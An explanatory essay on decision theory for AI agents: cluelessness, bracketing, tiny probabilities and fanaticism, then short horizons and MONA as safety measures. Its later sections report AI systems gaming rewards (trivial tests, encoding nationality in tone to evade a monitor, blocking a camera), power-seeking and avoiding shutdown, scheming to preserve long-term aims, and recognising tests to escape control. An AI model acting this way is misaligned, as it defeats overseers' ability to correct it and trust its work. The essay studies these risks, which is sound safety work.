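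Kollin and colleagues reply that the agent should first discard every plan that fails the ordinary comparison of totals, then use bracketing to choose among the rest. Ending with X or X⁻ is worse than ending with Z under every probability, so the agent discards both. It then chooses Y over Z for Ann's sake. An agent that follows this procedure never gives up something for a strictly worse version of it.

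The procedure blocks the exploitation, but the agent ends up with Y even though bracketing ranks X⁻ above Y when applied to those two options alone. Kollin and colleagues also acknowledge that their procedure may fail to recommend gathering information that would let the agent assess more of the consequences. This hardly matters for someone choosing once between two charities, but it could be a serious flaw for an agent that acts every day for decades.

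If the agent only has to pick one of X, Y and Z, it can't be exploited, but every option loses to another. Kollin and colleagues suggest ruling out an option only if some other option beats both it and everything it beats. The agent may then choose any of the three, but not X⁻.

### Who the beneficiaries are

Bracketing also depends on how the agent divides up the consequences. If almost every act changes who will exist, as in the example of the old lady crossing the road, then some future people will exist only if the donor supports Against Malaria, and others only if the donor supports Make-A-Wish. If existing with a good life counts as better for someone than never existing, each group gives the donor a reason to support the charity that leads to its existence. Both groups could be enormous, and the donor may be unable to say which has more at stake, so the benefit to the children with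 malaria no longer settles which charity to support.

Kollin and colleagues suggest that regions of space and time may work better, since the same region exists whatever the donor does. The donor can't tell which charity is better for a given region in the year 2500, and so sets that region aside. This produces the intuitive answer, but a region seems to matter morally only because of the people who live there.

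The problem also affects the choice between the two versions. In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, held an essay competition on cluelessness that drew 76 entries (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*). In one of the winning essays, Impartial Partially (a pseudonym) defends bottom-up bracketing, arguing that moral reasons come from individual people, so if Ann would object to plan B and nobody has a clear objection to plan A, the agent should choose A, whatever the totals.

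One of the judges' comments in *Results* raises an objection. The name "Twiggy" could refer to whoever would get 20 points under plan B, who is Cara if there is a drought and Ben if there isn't. Either way, Twiggy gets nothing under plan A and so has a clear objection to it, much stronger than Ann's objection to B. The person who would get 10 points under A gets nothing under B, but those 10 points and Ann's 1 add up to only 11, which is less than Twiggy's 20. Bottom-up bracketing now favours plan B, although only the way the agent identifies people has changed. A defender would have to explain why "Ben" picks out a person with a claim on the agent and "Twiggy" doesn't. That distinction seems plausible when Ben is alive today, but much less so for people centuries from now, whom the agent can identify only by description.

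### Other ways out

The competition asked for criticisms of DiGiovanni's argument that people who want to do good impartially can't say which acts do more good. PhilEvents' *CFP* summarises the argument as saying that evidence about long-run consequences is too coarse to compare acts, whether the agent uses careful estimates or informal guesses. Two of the winning essays try to get more guidance from imprecise probabilities without bracketing.

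Elliott Thornley's essay uses acts that are not best under any probability function in the agent's set. Suppose the set contains two functions. Act A has an expected value of 10 under the first and 0 under the second, act B has 0 and 10, and act C has 4 and 4. No act is better than another under both functions, so maximality permits all three. But tossing a fair coin to choose between A and B has an expected value of 5 under both functions, which is better than C, so an agent that can randomise can rule out C.

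The argument narrows the choice, but perhaps only slightly. One judge replied that being best under some probability function is weak support for an act, because the act may look terrible under another. For example, staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be best on one view, while leaving to campaign for a pause in AI development might be best on another. The judge also questioned whether agents with imprecise probabilities have to prefer randomising.

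In *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, Magnus Vinding (2026) argues that maximality gives outliers too much influence. There is no sharp line between plausible and implausible probabilities, yet under maximality one extreme probability function can make two acts incomparable. In the charity example, Against Malaria is clearly better if the highest plausible chance of running out of resources after donating to it is 35%, but the donations are incomparable if that chance is 37%.

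Vinding proposes degrees of preference instead. One suggested formula divides the difference between the midpoints of the two ranges of expected value by the sum of their half-widths. Against Malaria has a range from −60 to 30, with a midpoint of −15 and a half-width of 45, and Make-A-Wish has a single value of 6. The result is 21/45, or about 0.47, in favour of Make-A-Wish, whereas bracketing recommends Against Malaria. If the highest chance of running out is 40% instead of 80%, Against Malaria's range becomes 0 to 30, and the result is 0.6 in its favour.

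The example shows that a graded rule still depends on where the range ends, which one of the judges objected to. Its numbers are invented, so it doesn't show which charity is better. In practice, the ends of the range are so vague that an agent may not even be able to say that it has some degree of preference for one act. The formula is still an improvement, because it removes the sudden switch from a clear preference to none.

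*Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing* (DiGiovanni, 2025) extends bracketing from beneficiaries to moral views. An agent that adds up all consequences impartially may be unable to say that kicking a puppy is wrong, since the kick might somehow change the distant future for the better. But most people also give some weight to other views, such as that they should follow their conscience. DiGiovanni proposes that the agent set aside the views that can't rank kicking against not kicking and decide by the rest, which clearly forbid the kick. This avoids the worst results of cluelessness without claiming to know the long-run effects. However, the agent must now divide up moral views instead of beneficiaries, and the answer can depend on whether it counts a moral outlook as one view or several.

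The competition's judges, Mogensen, Clifton and DiGiovanni, reported that the essays had not significantly changed their minds. All three had helped to develop the arguments the essays attacked, so their verdict is not independent. One judge also doubted that the best-motivated versions of bracketing would guide action, because a donation seems to be good for some far-future people and bad for others. This doubt, however, counts against a theory that two of the judges had co-written.

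### What an agent could set aside

Kollin and colleagues think bracketing favours acting on nearer effects, because agents are usually more clueless about later ones. Greaves and William MacAskill had argued that an agent's probabilities can't reasonably be imprecise enough to defeat the case for focusing on the far future. They doubted that any reasonable set of probabilities includes one on which work to reduce AI risk saves only 0.001 lives per $100. Others, including Christian Tarsney, point to lasting outcomes such as human extinction, whose value would be fairly clear. Kollin and colleagues answer that an agent can know extinction is bad without knowing which acts make it less likely. For example, reducing nuclear arsenals might weaken deterrence, and research meant to prevent pandemics might help someone build a biological weapon.

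This answer is strongest for acts that work through politics or other people's reactions, and much weaker for simple physical processes such as flushing out silt, whose effect on storage has a clear direction even 50 years away. The effect of flushing on next year's local election may be much harder to assess. Kollin and colleagues make the same general point against discounting by date, since an agent can be more clueless about an earlier effect than a later one. An agent that left out everything after 30 years would ignore the effect on storage at 50 years but still count the effect on the election.

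An agent that set aside only what it couldn't assess would therefore have to sort its effects by direction. Chance effects on who is born would drop out because they balance in expectation, while the extra storage would still count. The town's growth would be the doubtful case. Under maximality, that growth might leave the agent free to flush or not. An agent that used bracketing could set the growth aside and decide by storage, flood risk and lost electricity, provided its way of dividing up the consequences didn't bring the conflict back.

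The agent would also need to try to assess an effect before setting it aside. The reservoir benchmark omits silt because of how its designers set up the task, not because anyone found silt's effects impossible to judge. An agent that treated everything outside its world model as unknowable could avoid responsibility for a harm by never looking into it. Bracketing may not give the agent enough reason to investigate, so a designer would probably have to require it separately.

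None of these arguments covers a very small risk with a clear direction. If a large release raises the chance that the dam fails by one in a million, the agent knows that this effect is harmful and would need a different reason to ignore it.

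## Whether very improbable remote effects can be left out

Whether an agent can ignore a one-in-a-million risk depends on the stakes, even though the event will almost certainly never happen. If the agent would lose 1,000 points from the dam's failure, raising the probability of failure by one in a million reduces expected value by 0.001 points, which hardly matters. If it would lose 10 million points, the same increase reduces expected value by 10 points, more than three times the value of the water that release 7 wastes. The stakes can be much higher for effects on the far future, because they may last for millions of years and involve enormous numbers of people.

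### A tiny change in the chance of survival

*The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney 2023) compares two ways of spending $1 million. One is public health work in poor countries, which would produce about 10,000 years of healthy life if saving a life costs $3,000 and adds 30 healthy years. The other is research to reduce the risk of human extinction, for instance from a pandemic. Tarsney counts only the benefits of this research that come more than 1,000 years from now.

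The research grant hardly changes humanity's chance of surviving those 1,000 years. Tarsney assumes that if everyone spent the whole period working only on survival, they could raise the chance by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about 20,000 hours of work out of a total of 10¹⁶, so it would raise the chance by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, or one in 50 trillion. Tarsney deliberately chose a low figure, and one published estimate implies a change of 10⁻⁷ for the same money.

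Even if the grant saves humanity, a later event may wipe out the difference. Humanity might die out in another catastrophe. Or, if humanity had died out early, another intelligent species might eventually have taken its place. Let r be the yearly rate of such events, and measure t from the end of the first 1,000 years. The expected benefit is then

p · ∫ v(t)·e^(−rt) dt

where p is the change in the chance of survival and v(t) is the value that a surviving civilization produces per year. The factor e^(−rt) is the chance that no such event has happened by time t. So r works as a discount rate, but one based on a hazard and not on pure time preference.

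In Tarsney's *steady-state model*, people stay on Earth and v remains at 6 billion healthy life-years per year. The integral is then roughly v/r, so the grant is worth about 0.00012/r healthy life-years. This exceeds 10,000 only if r is below about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸, or one event every 83 million years. Tarsney considers this threshold very demanding, since the yearly chance that another intelligent species evolves on Earth may alone be higher.

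In the *cubic growth model*, people start settling other stars after 1,000 years and spread in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light. Each star supports 300 million people on average. The settled volume grows with the cube of time, and so does the number of settled stars while people are still within the Milky Way. Because the integral of t³·e^(−rt) is 6/r⁴, halving r makes the benefit from settlement about 16 times as large. The grant beats the health work if r is below about 0.000135 per year, or one event every 7,400 years.

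| Yearly rate r | Grant's expected healthy life-years, cubic model | Steady-state model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| 0.001 | 3.4 | 0.12 |
| 0.0001 | 33,200 | 1.2 |
| 0.00001 | 332 million | 12 |
| 0.000001 | 474 billion | 120 |

Exponential decline eventually outweighs cubic growth, however small r is. If r is 0.00001, 99% of the benefit comes within about a million years.

It is hard to tell whether the true rate is above or below 0.000135 (0.0135% a year). The most pessimistic estimate of today's extinction risk that Tarsney found implies a rate of about 0.7% a year, and most others imply at least 0.01%. The rate could be much lower once people live around many stars, but distance might give little protection against engineered diseases or hostile AI.

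### What uncertainty about the rate changes

An agent that doesn't know r should average the benefits over the possible rates. If it assigns a probability of one in a thousand to settlement and, given settlement, one in a thousand to a rate of one in a million or lower, the joint probability is one in a million. The expected benefit is then a millionth of 474 billion healthy life-years, or 474,000, even if the grant achieves nothing in all other cases. That is 47 times the benefit of the health work. The low rates contribute most of the average, just as they do when an agent discounts for an unknown hazard.

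So the agent can be almost certain that the future is unfavourable to the research and still choose it. Tarsney's calculation assumes that the agent can give a precise probability to the grant doing more good than harm, which it cannot do if the arguments about cluelessness are right. Even if it can, the grant has to make the difference to survival, and settlement and a low rate both have to follow. On these figures, the probability of all three is 2 × 10⁻²⁰.

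Tarsney suggests a way to measure how far a choice depends on such small probabilities. The method removes the same amount of probability from the best and worst ends of each option's range of outcomes, and finds how much must be removed before the choice changes. Removing 10⁻¹⁸ or less could be enough to favour the health work under cautious assumptions, while it might take 10⁻⁸ or more under optimistic ones. Tarsney concludes that the case for the research holds if the agent maximizes expected value, but that it may depend on a willingness to do so even when very small probabilities decide the choice.

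### Pascal's mugging

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, named an extreme version of this problem *Pascal's mugging* in 2007, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later turned it into a dialogue. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) gives a version in which a stranger asks for a small amount of money and promises to use magic to provide a thousand quadrillion (10¹⁸) happy days in the Seventh Dimension. If the money is worth one happy day, paying has the higher expected value whenever the probability that the stranger will keep the promise is above 10⁻¹⁸. If the victim thinks the probability is lower, the stranger can promise more days.

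A sensible reply is that larger promises are less believable. If the probability falls at least as fast as the promise grows, the stranger gains nothing by raising the offer. The economist Robin Hanson proposed this kind of probability penalty for any hypothesis that one person can affect a vast number of others. Yudkowsky objected that an agent using this penalty might have to reject such a hypothesis even when the evidence for it was overwhelming.

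A mathematical result shows that one well-known way of assigning probabilities can't penalize large promises enough. AIXI and similar theoretical agents use a *universal prior*, which gives some probability to every computable environment. De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, proved that if such an agent's utility has no upper limit, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If it has no lower limit either, it is always undefined. (Utility here is the number an agent gives to an outcome when it calculates expected value.)

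The proof uses the fact that short programs can produce extremely large numbers. If all possible programs are numbered, B(n) is the largest number that any of the first n programs outputs before stopping. No computable function stays above B(n) forever. For each n, de Blanc constructs an environment that fits everything the agent has seen so far and gives the agent a utility of at least B(n). Because the prior has a computable lower bound, the probabilities of these environments shrink no faster than some computable function. So for infinitely many of them, the utility multiplied by the probability is at least 1, and the expected utility sum does not converge.

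This can happen even without a mugger. Opening the gates and keeping them shut both have infinite or undefined expected utility, so the agent can't compare them. More observations don't help, because infinitely many of the environments that cause the problem always remain possible. Discounting later rewards doesn't help either unless the rewards are bounded, since an environment could deliver an enormous reward at the next step.

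The theorem assumes that utility depends only on what the agent perceives and that a computer can find outcomes with utility above any given level. It would not apply to an agent with a different kind of utility function, or to one that considers fewer environments, as every practical agent does. De Blanc suggests that the simplest solution may be to bound utility. The earlier *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) shows, in a simpler setting, that a computable utility function gives finite expected utilities only if it is bounded.

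### Bounded utility

Suppose an agent assigns a utility of n/(n + 1,000,000) to saving n lives, which approaches 1 as n grows but never reaches it. Saving one life then has a utility of about one millionth. If a stranger promises to save some number of lives, and the probability that the stranger will do so is one in a trillion, the promise has an expected utility of less than one trillionth, however large the number. The agent would therefore rather save one person for certain than rely on the promise.

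But the same agent is almost indifferent to further increases once the numbers are large. Saving a billion lives has a utility of 0.999001, so the agent prefers saving a billion for certain to a 99.9% chance of saving a trillion. *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2020) gives an example that involves no small probabilities. On the toss of a fair coin, one option gives someone 10¹⁰ extra years of happy life for heads and an hour of misery for tails. The other gives 10⁸⁰ years for heads and two hours of misery for tails. If the utility of 10¹⁰ years is already very close to the limit, the agent chooses the first option to avoid the possible extra hour of misery.

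A bound can also make the agent's choices depend on distant events it can't affect, even though those events shouldn't change whether people on Earth are worth helping. In the example above, saving a million people normally adds 0.5 to the agent's utility. If someone in another galaxy has already saved a billion people, and the agent counts them too, saving a million here adds only about 0.000001.

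An agent with bounded utility may still base its choices on some very improbable possibilities. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians can't quite disprove a conspiracy theory that the past was terrible. If the past was good, total value is already near the limit, and helping everyone alive adds almost nothing. The agent may therefore prefer an option that helps only a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true, over one that helps everyone alive. Kosonen shows that an agent that values total welfare but has bounded utility can choose an option that is worse for some people and better for nobody.

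A bound on the agent's score is easier to defend when it reflects a real limit. One reservoir can do only so much good or harm to the town, so bounding the score needn't distort the agent's choices. But a bound alone doesn't guarantee that a best policy exists. The payment from the button that pays more each day is bounded, yet there is no best day to press it because the payment is always larger the next day.

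### Ignoring probabilities below a threshold

Another remedy is to treat very small probabilities as zero. Kosonen traces this idea to the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli. Nicholas Smith argued that agents may ignore such probabilities but don't have to. Bradley Monton later argued, in 2019, that rationality requires ignoring them.

The simplest version, in which the agent ignores any outcome whose probability is below a threshold, depends on how the agent divides up the outcomes. Suppose the chance that a dam fails this month is one in a million and the threshold is one in ten million. The agent counts the risk if it treats failure as a single outcome. If it treats failure on each of the 30 days as a separate outcome, each has a probability of one in 30 million, so the agent ignores them all.

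Dividing a decision into many small ones causes a similar problem. An agent with a threshold of one in 100,000 would ignore a one-in-a-million risk from each daily release. Over 10,000 days, those risks add up to a 1% chance of failure. In Tarsney's example, an agent would ignore each of 500 billion grants, although together they would raise humanity's chance of survival by one percentage point.

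Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version, called *tail discounting*. The agent orders the outcomes from worst to best and ignores a fixed amount of probability at each end, except to break ties. Splitting the dam's failure into 30 days no longer matters, because all 30 outcomes stay at the bad end of the list. But small differences in probability near the threshold now matter far too much. An agent that ignores the top 0.001% would prefer a 0.0011% chance of saving one life to a 0.0009% chance of saving 10⁸⁰. It would also still give up any certain benefit for a 0.0011% chance of something large enough, which seems almost as reckless as doing so for a 0.001% chance.

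Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise rule for ignoring small probabilities leads either to similarly extreme choices or to circular preferences, even if the threshold varies with the context.

Thresholds can also make an agent give up points needlessly over a series of choices. Suppose an agent ignores probabilities below one in a thousand and will receive 1 point if a fair coin lands heads. After heads, someone will offer to swap that point for a 0.15% chance of a million points. The agent would accept, because 0.15% is above the threshold and the gamble is worth 1,500 points on average. Before the toss, however, the chance of winning the million is only 0.075%, so the agent ignores it and considers the swap a mistake. It would give up 0.1 points now to block the later offer, although it could simply refuse the swap without losing any points.

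The agent has learned nothing surprising between the two choices, since it knew the coin might land heads. In *Probability discounting and money pumps*, Kosonen (2024) shows that this weakness arises because thresholds violate *Independence*, a standard axiom of expected utility theory. Under this axiom, if one prospect is better than another, a chance of getting the first is better than an equal chance of getting the second, as long as the alternative is the same in both cases. An agent might avoid exploitation by keeping to its original plan, but Kosonen concludes that the problem still makes discounting small probabilities less plausible.

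### The case for accepting long odds

Philosophers use *fanaticism* to mean the view that a tiny chance of a sufficiently large benefit is better than any certain, finite one. Its defenders argue that the alternatives are worse. Beckstead and Thomas imagine someone who is about to die and has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a 99.9% chance of 10 years, then a 99.8% chance of 100 years, and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by 10 and its probability by 0.999. After 50,000 swaps, the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of an unimaginably long life and will almost certainly die at once.

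Each swap offers an enormous gain for a tiny extra risk, so each looks like an improvement. To avoid the result of making every swap, the person must either refuse at least one or deny that a series of improvements leads to something better. Someone who accepts bounded utility or tail discounting will refuse some of the swaps.

The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson defends fanaticism with an argument about distant events. Kosonen's *Expected Value Fanaticism* (2025) gives a version that uses small numbers. Suppose an agent can either save one life for certain or take a 19% chance of saving 10. On a distant planet, there is a 19% chance that nobody will be saved, and a 9% chance for each number of lives saved from one to nine. The agent's gamble pays off exactly when nobody on the planet is saved.

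| Total lives saved on both planets | If the agent plays safe | If the agent gambles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 9% |
| 2 to 9, each | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 9% | 19% |

Gambling moves 10 percentage points of probability from the worst total to the best, so it must be better overall. If what happens on a planet the agent can't affect is irrelevant to its choice, gambling must also be better when that planet is left out. The same argument works for a one-in-a-million chance of saving slightly over a million lives, if the uncertainty about the distant planet is large enough.

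The claim that distant events never matter leads to contradictions when prospects have infinitely many possible outcomes. Defenders can limit the claim to distant events that are statistically independent of the agent's options, and Wilkinson's original argument needs only this weaker version. They still have to explain why independence matters.

Zhao offers another defence in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, arguing that over a long series of decisions, all but the most risk-averse agents would prefer always to choose the option with the highest expected value, because gains and losses tend to even out. This is a good reason to count a one-in-a-million risk that thousands of dams face every day. It is a much weaker reason to take a gamble with a 2 × 10⁻²⁰ chance of success, since an agent would need about 50 quintillion such independent gambles to expect one success. Kosonen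 makes the same point against long-run arguments in general, arguing that refusing some gambles is almost certain to be the better policy.

Fanaticism is also vulnerable to a money pump. In the *St. Petersburg game*, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins 2ⁿ points if that takes n tosses. Every possible prize is finite, but the expected prize is infinite. Suppose an agent holds a ticket for a slightly better version, which awards one extra point. Once it sees its prize, it will give up 100 points to exchange that prize for a new ordinary game. Knowing this, it would give up 50 points in advance to prevent the exchange, though it could keep those points by refusing the exchange later. Exploitability is therefore not a reason to prefer fanaticism to thresholds, at least if such unlimited games are possible.

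The problem is worse when outcomes can be infinitely valuable. Beckstead and Thomas show that, under weak assumptions, a fanatical agent prefers any chance of an infinite benefit to any finite benefit. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* argues that such an agent would in practice spend all its effort looking for slight differences in the probability of infinite value. The agent could ignore these differences only if they cancelled exactly, which would be suspiciously convenient.

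Tarsney has proposed a compromise in which an agent may depart from expected value, but must not choose an option if another is at least as likely to reach every level of total value and more likely to reach some. Uncertainty about the rest of the universe means that options with higher expected value are more often better in this sense, but less easily when they depend on tiny probabilities. Tarsney thinks the agent probably still has to fund the research under this rule, though other reasonable estimates could reverse the answer.

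### Cutting off by probability and by date

A cut-off by probability and a cut-off by date discard different things. If the reservoir agent ignores everything after 30 years, it leaves out silting in 50 years, which is almost certain, but counts a one-in-a-million chance that the dam fails tomorrow. If it instead ignores probabilities below one in 100,000, it counts the silting and leaves out the dam failure. Both rules exclude Tarsney's grant, but a cut-off at 1,000 years would exclude it even if the grant raised humanity's chance of survival by 10 percentage points. In the cubic model, such a grant would be worth over a billion times as much as the health work, even at a rate of 0.001 a year.

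A cutoff date is easier to apply consistently than a probability threshold. The silt arrives in the same year however the agent describes it, while the probability of an outcome depends on how finely the agent divides the possibilities. An agent that ignores everything after a fixed calendar date also keeps to its plans, unlike the agent with a probability threshold in the coin example. But this consistency doesn't justify ignoring large, predictable harms after that date. A probability threshold at least addresses the tiny probability that makes Pascal's mugging seem absurd.

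An engineer may still have a good practical reason to leave out improbable outcomes, because evaluating each one takes time. If every outcome is worth between −M and M points, and the omitted outcomes have a total probability of ε, counting them as zero changes an action's expected value by at most ε·M. For a dam whose failure would be a loss of 10 million points, omitting outcomes with a total probability of one in a billion changes the result by at most 0.01 points. The engineer has to add up all the omitted probabilities, including those from repeated decisions, and needs a credible limit on the damage, which is not available in Pascal's mugging.

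## Short horizons as a safety measure

Ignoring distant effects might make an agent safer, even if those effects matter and the agent could forecast them. Acquiring money, computing power or influence usually takes time to benefit an agent. So does resisting correction, because an agent that stops its operators from switching it off gains only from what it does afterwards. An agent that gives no weight to that later period has less reason to do either.

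*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that planners with short-term aims have less time to gain and use power, and less to gain from pretending to behave well when that requires sacrifices. *Scheming AIs* (2023) gives the example of a world in which no AI could seize control from humans within the next six months. A system that cares only about its reward during a shorter episode would gain nothing by helping to prepare a takeover. It would have a reason to report other systems' takeover plans if doing so earned it more reward.

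### When gaining power pays

Suppose the reservoir agent earns 1 point a day. It could instead earn nothing for 10 days while it gains control of two neighbouring reservoirs, and then earn 3 points a day forever. With a daily discount factor of γ, carrying on as before is worth 1/(1−γ), and expanding is worth 3γ¹⁰/(1−γ). Expanding scores higher only if γ¹⁰ is above one-third, which means a γ above about 0.896. For an agent that doesn't discount but has a fixed horizon, expanding scores higher only if the horizon is longer than 15 days.

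These thresholds depend on what the agent can do, so a horizon that is safe for one system may be too long for a more capable one. If the agent could gain control in two days, for example, the detour would earn more reward at any γ above 0.577, or with any horizon longer than three days.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked how common such incentives are across possible goals. They measured an agent's power in a state by how well it could do from there, on average, under many different reward functions:

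POWER(s,γ) = ((1−γ)/γ) · E[ V*(s) − R(s) ]

R is a randomly chosen reward function, and V*(s) is the best expected return from state s under R. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't affect the reward for the state it is already in. The factor in front puts the result on the scale of a single reward.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that is switched off stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average value of one such number. An agent in a control room can move to any of three states and stay there, so its power is 3/4, the average value of the highest of three such numbers.

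Suppose the agent must either let its operators switch it off at once or head for the control room, which is d steps away. For a random reward function, the chance that heading for the control room is better is 1/2 + γᵈ/4.

| γ | Control room 1 step away | Control room 100 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 72.5% | 50.0% |
| 0.99 | 74.8% | 59.2% |
| 0.999 | 75.0% | 72.6% |

A low discount factor removes most of an agent's incentive to seek power it could gain only in the distant future, but much less of its incentive to seek power it could gain soon. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) similarly suggests that greedier policies may tend to gather short-term power.

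Turner and colleagues proved that, whatever the discount factor γ, one action is optimal for at least as many goals as another if it keeps open a copy of every future the other offers, and more. They count goals by shuffling which states get which rewards. A second result, on shutdown, covers a wider range of environments but only agents that maximise average reward, the limiting case as γ approaches 1. For most goals, such agents do best to avoid being switched off. Turner and colleagues conjectured that optimal agents with γ close to 1 also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

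These theorems assume a perfectly optimal agent that can see the whole state of a finite world. Designers also don't pick goals at random. The results show that many goals would reward power-seeking, but not how often trained systems will have such goals.

### A proposed ban on capable long-term planners

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues drew a policy conclusion from the same concern. If developers give an advanced system the aim of maximising a reward that people can withhold, the system has a strong incentive to take people out of the loop when it gets the chance. They extend this argument to *long-term planning agents* in general. According to Kraus, who interviewed Michael Cohen for a podcast, the article defines these as algorithms designed to produce plans and to prefer those they expect to serve a given goal better over a long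 period.

CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024) describes a dilemma in testing such agents. To find out whether an agent would escape human control, a tester would have to give it a real chance to escape, and it might succeed. Cohen told Kraus that a fake chance would work only until an agent recognised the test and behaved well to pass it. Cohen and colleagues therefore propose that governments ban developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

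Cohen accepts that some of these agents would be harmless or even magnificent, but says nobody knows how to build those reliably. He would relax the ban once somebody did. Until then, the ban would also stop some safe systems. Regulators would have to decide what counts as a "long" period and find a measurable proxy for dangerous capability. *Position* (2025) argues for regulating agents by the sequences of actions they take autonomously, which may be easier to observe than how far ahead they plan.

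Cohen had also helped design an agent with a short horizon. It talks to a person in a sealed room and tries to maximize only its reward during the current episode. When the person presses a button to leave, the episode ends before the door opens. The agent may be able to predict how its advice will affect the outside world, but those effects can't change its reward. Cohen acknowledges that an agent isolated this way couldn't interact quickly with the economy.

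### How MONA works

An agent with a short horizon can still carry out long plans if somebody else supplies the foresight. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) introduces a training method from Google DeepMind based on this idea, called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). The method is meant to prevent multi-step *reward hacking*. Reward hacking is when an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. In the multi-step kind, the agent needs at least two steps to do this and no single step is enough, so an overseer who checks each step may see nothing wrong.

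Training with MONA repeats four steps:

1. The agent takes one action, such as writing a reply or sending a request to a website.
2. An overseer, who may be a person or another model, predicts how much the action will help with the rest of the task and scores it accordingly. The overseer doesn't use the action's actual later results.
3. The training algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the immediate reward plus this approval score, r_I(s,a) + r_A(s,a).
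4. The agent takes its next action, and the process repeats. Rewards from later steps never count towards earlier ones.

This is equivalent to setting γ to 0 and adding the overseer's forecast to the reward. In the earlier flood example, release 7 gives up 3 points today to reduce expected flood damage a month later by 5 points. An agent that looks only one day ahead picks release 4. If the overseer foresees the reduction in damage and gives release 7 an extra 5 points of approval, the same agent picks release 7.

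Pitis's result already implied that an agent with γ = 0 can follow the best long-run policy if each reward includes the value of the next state. Farquhar and colleagues prove the same for a perfect overseer. If the approval scores instead reflect how well a human expert would do from the next state, the agent does at least as well as that expert, so it can outperform an agent that imitates the expert.

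The agent still has an incentive to influence its immediate reward and the overseer's opinion, for instance by making a bad action look good, but it has no incentive to prepare a reward hack that would increase its reward at a later step.

### Tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, using the same rewards for both methods. In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. The researchers rewarded tests for being correct but not for covering the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests and then code that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, it earned less reward in training, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

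In the second environment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text whether to approve the loan. The researchers designed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of the rewritten text, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model scored about as well as a model can without using nationality, and changing the applicant's nationality didn't affect its decisions.

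The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which an agent earns a point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. An agent that plans far enough ahead blocks the camera with one box so it can push in both. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) checked the data released for a neural-network version of this test. The ordinary agent hacked the reward 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. The MONA agent never hacked it and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

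These results support the basic mechanism, but the researchers built each environment to contain a particular hack, and the language-model tasks had only two steps. They also tried a longer task in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Ordinary training never produced the stable collusion they expected, so they couldn't test whether MONA would prevent it.

An overseer who scores an action by waiting to see how it turns out can bring back the problem that MONA is meant to solve. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model made from each summary. The agent again learned to hide nationality in the summary's tone, because doing so improved those decisions.

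Heath replaced the exact approval scores in Camera Dropbox with scores from classifiers trained to recognise intended and hacked behaviour. The best version produced no hacking, but the agent mostly failed at the task, behaving as intended 11.9% of the time. Heath's runs also had at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original neural-network experiments. It is therefore unclear whether hacking would have appeared with more training.

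### Long-term aims from short-term training

A system trained on short-term reward may still acquire long-term aims. *Scheming AIs* describes a model trained to collect as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes. The model might learn to want coins over all time, since that aim could earn just as much reward during training. Evolution is a loose analogy, since it has run for only a few billion years, yet some people care about what happens a trillion years from now. Aims also don't necessarily have time limits. A model given five minutes to solve a mathematics problem could still want it solved after the time is up.

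Training provides some protection, because a long-term aim lowers the reward whenever it distracts the model from the task. If a model has five minutes to work on a problem and spends them writing a public letter urging people to solve it this century, it gets a poor score. Developers can offer such choices in training and teach the model not to sacrifice short-term reward. This works best before the model understands that it is in training. Once it understands, a model with a long-term aim might choose the short-term reward to keep developers from changing that aim.

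Developers can also misjudge the horizon that their training encourages. *Scheming AIs* describes an experiment by Krueger and colleagues in which an agent could take 1 point each day or give 10 points to the next day's agent. The training method, a form of Q-learning, ignored rewards from later days, so the agent should always have taken the point. Yet two of the five agents shown learned to give the points away almost 90% of the time.

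Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA removes an incentive for multi-step reward hacking but doesn't guarantee that the agent won't hack. An agent might take the first steps of a hack because they happen to earn approval, or it might pursue aims it acquired from other training. A short training horizon is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a short horizon in the agent's own aims, which is much harder to verify.

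### The overseer's foresight

MONA leaves the forecasting to an overseer, who also has trouble predicting long-run effects. The human forecasters in Tetlock's study barely beat the base rate on border changes 25 years away, and the actions an overseer scores may have effects that are just as hard to predict.

Farquhar and colleagues reply that judging a proposed action is easier than finding a good plan. During training, the overseer can also take time to consult a prediction market or commission research. In Camera Dropbox, even when the researchers added a lot of random noise to the approval scores, the agent could still do well without hacking if they chose a suitable horizon. But real overseers' mistakes are often systematic. An overseer who never thinks about silt will overlook it every time, and averaging over many decisions won't correct the mistake.

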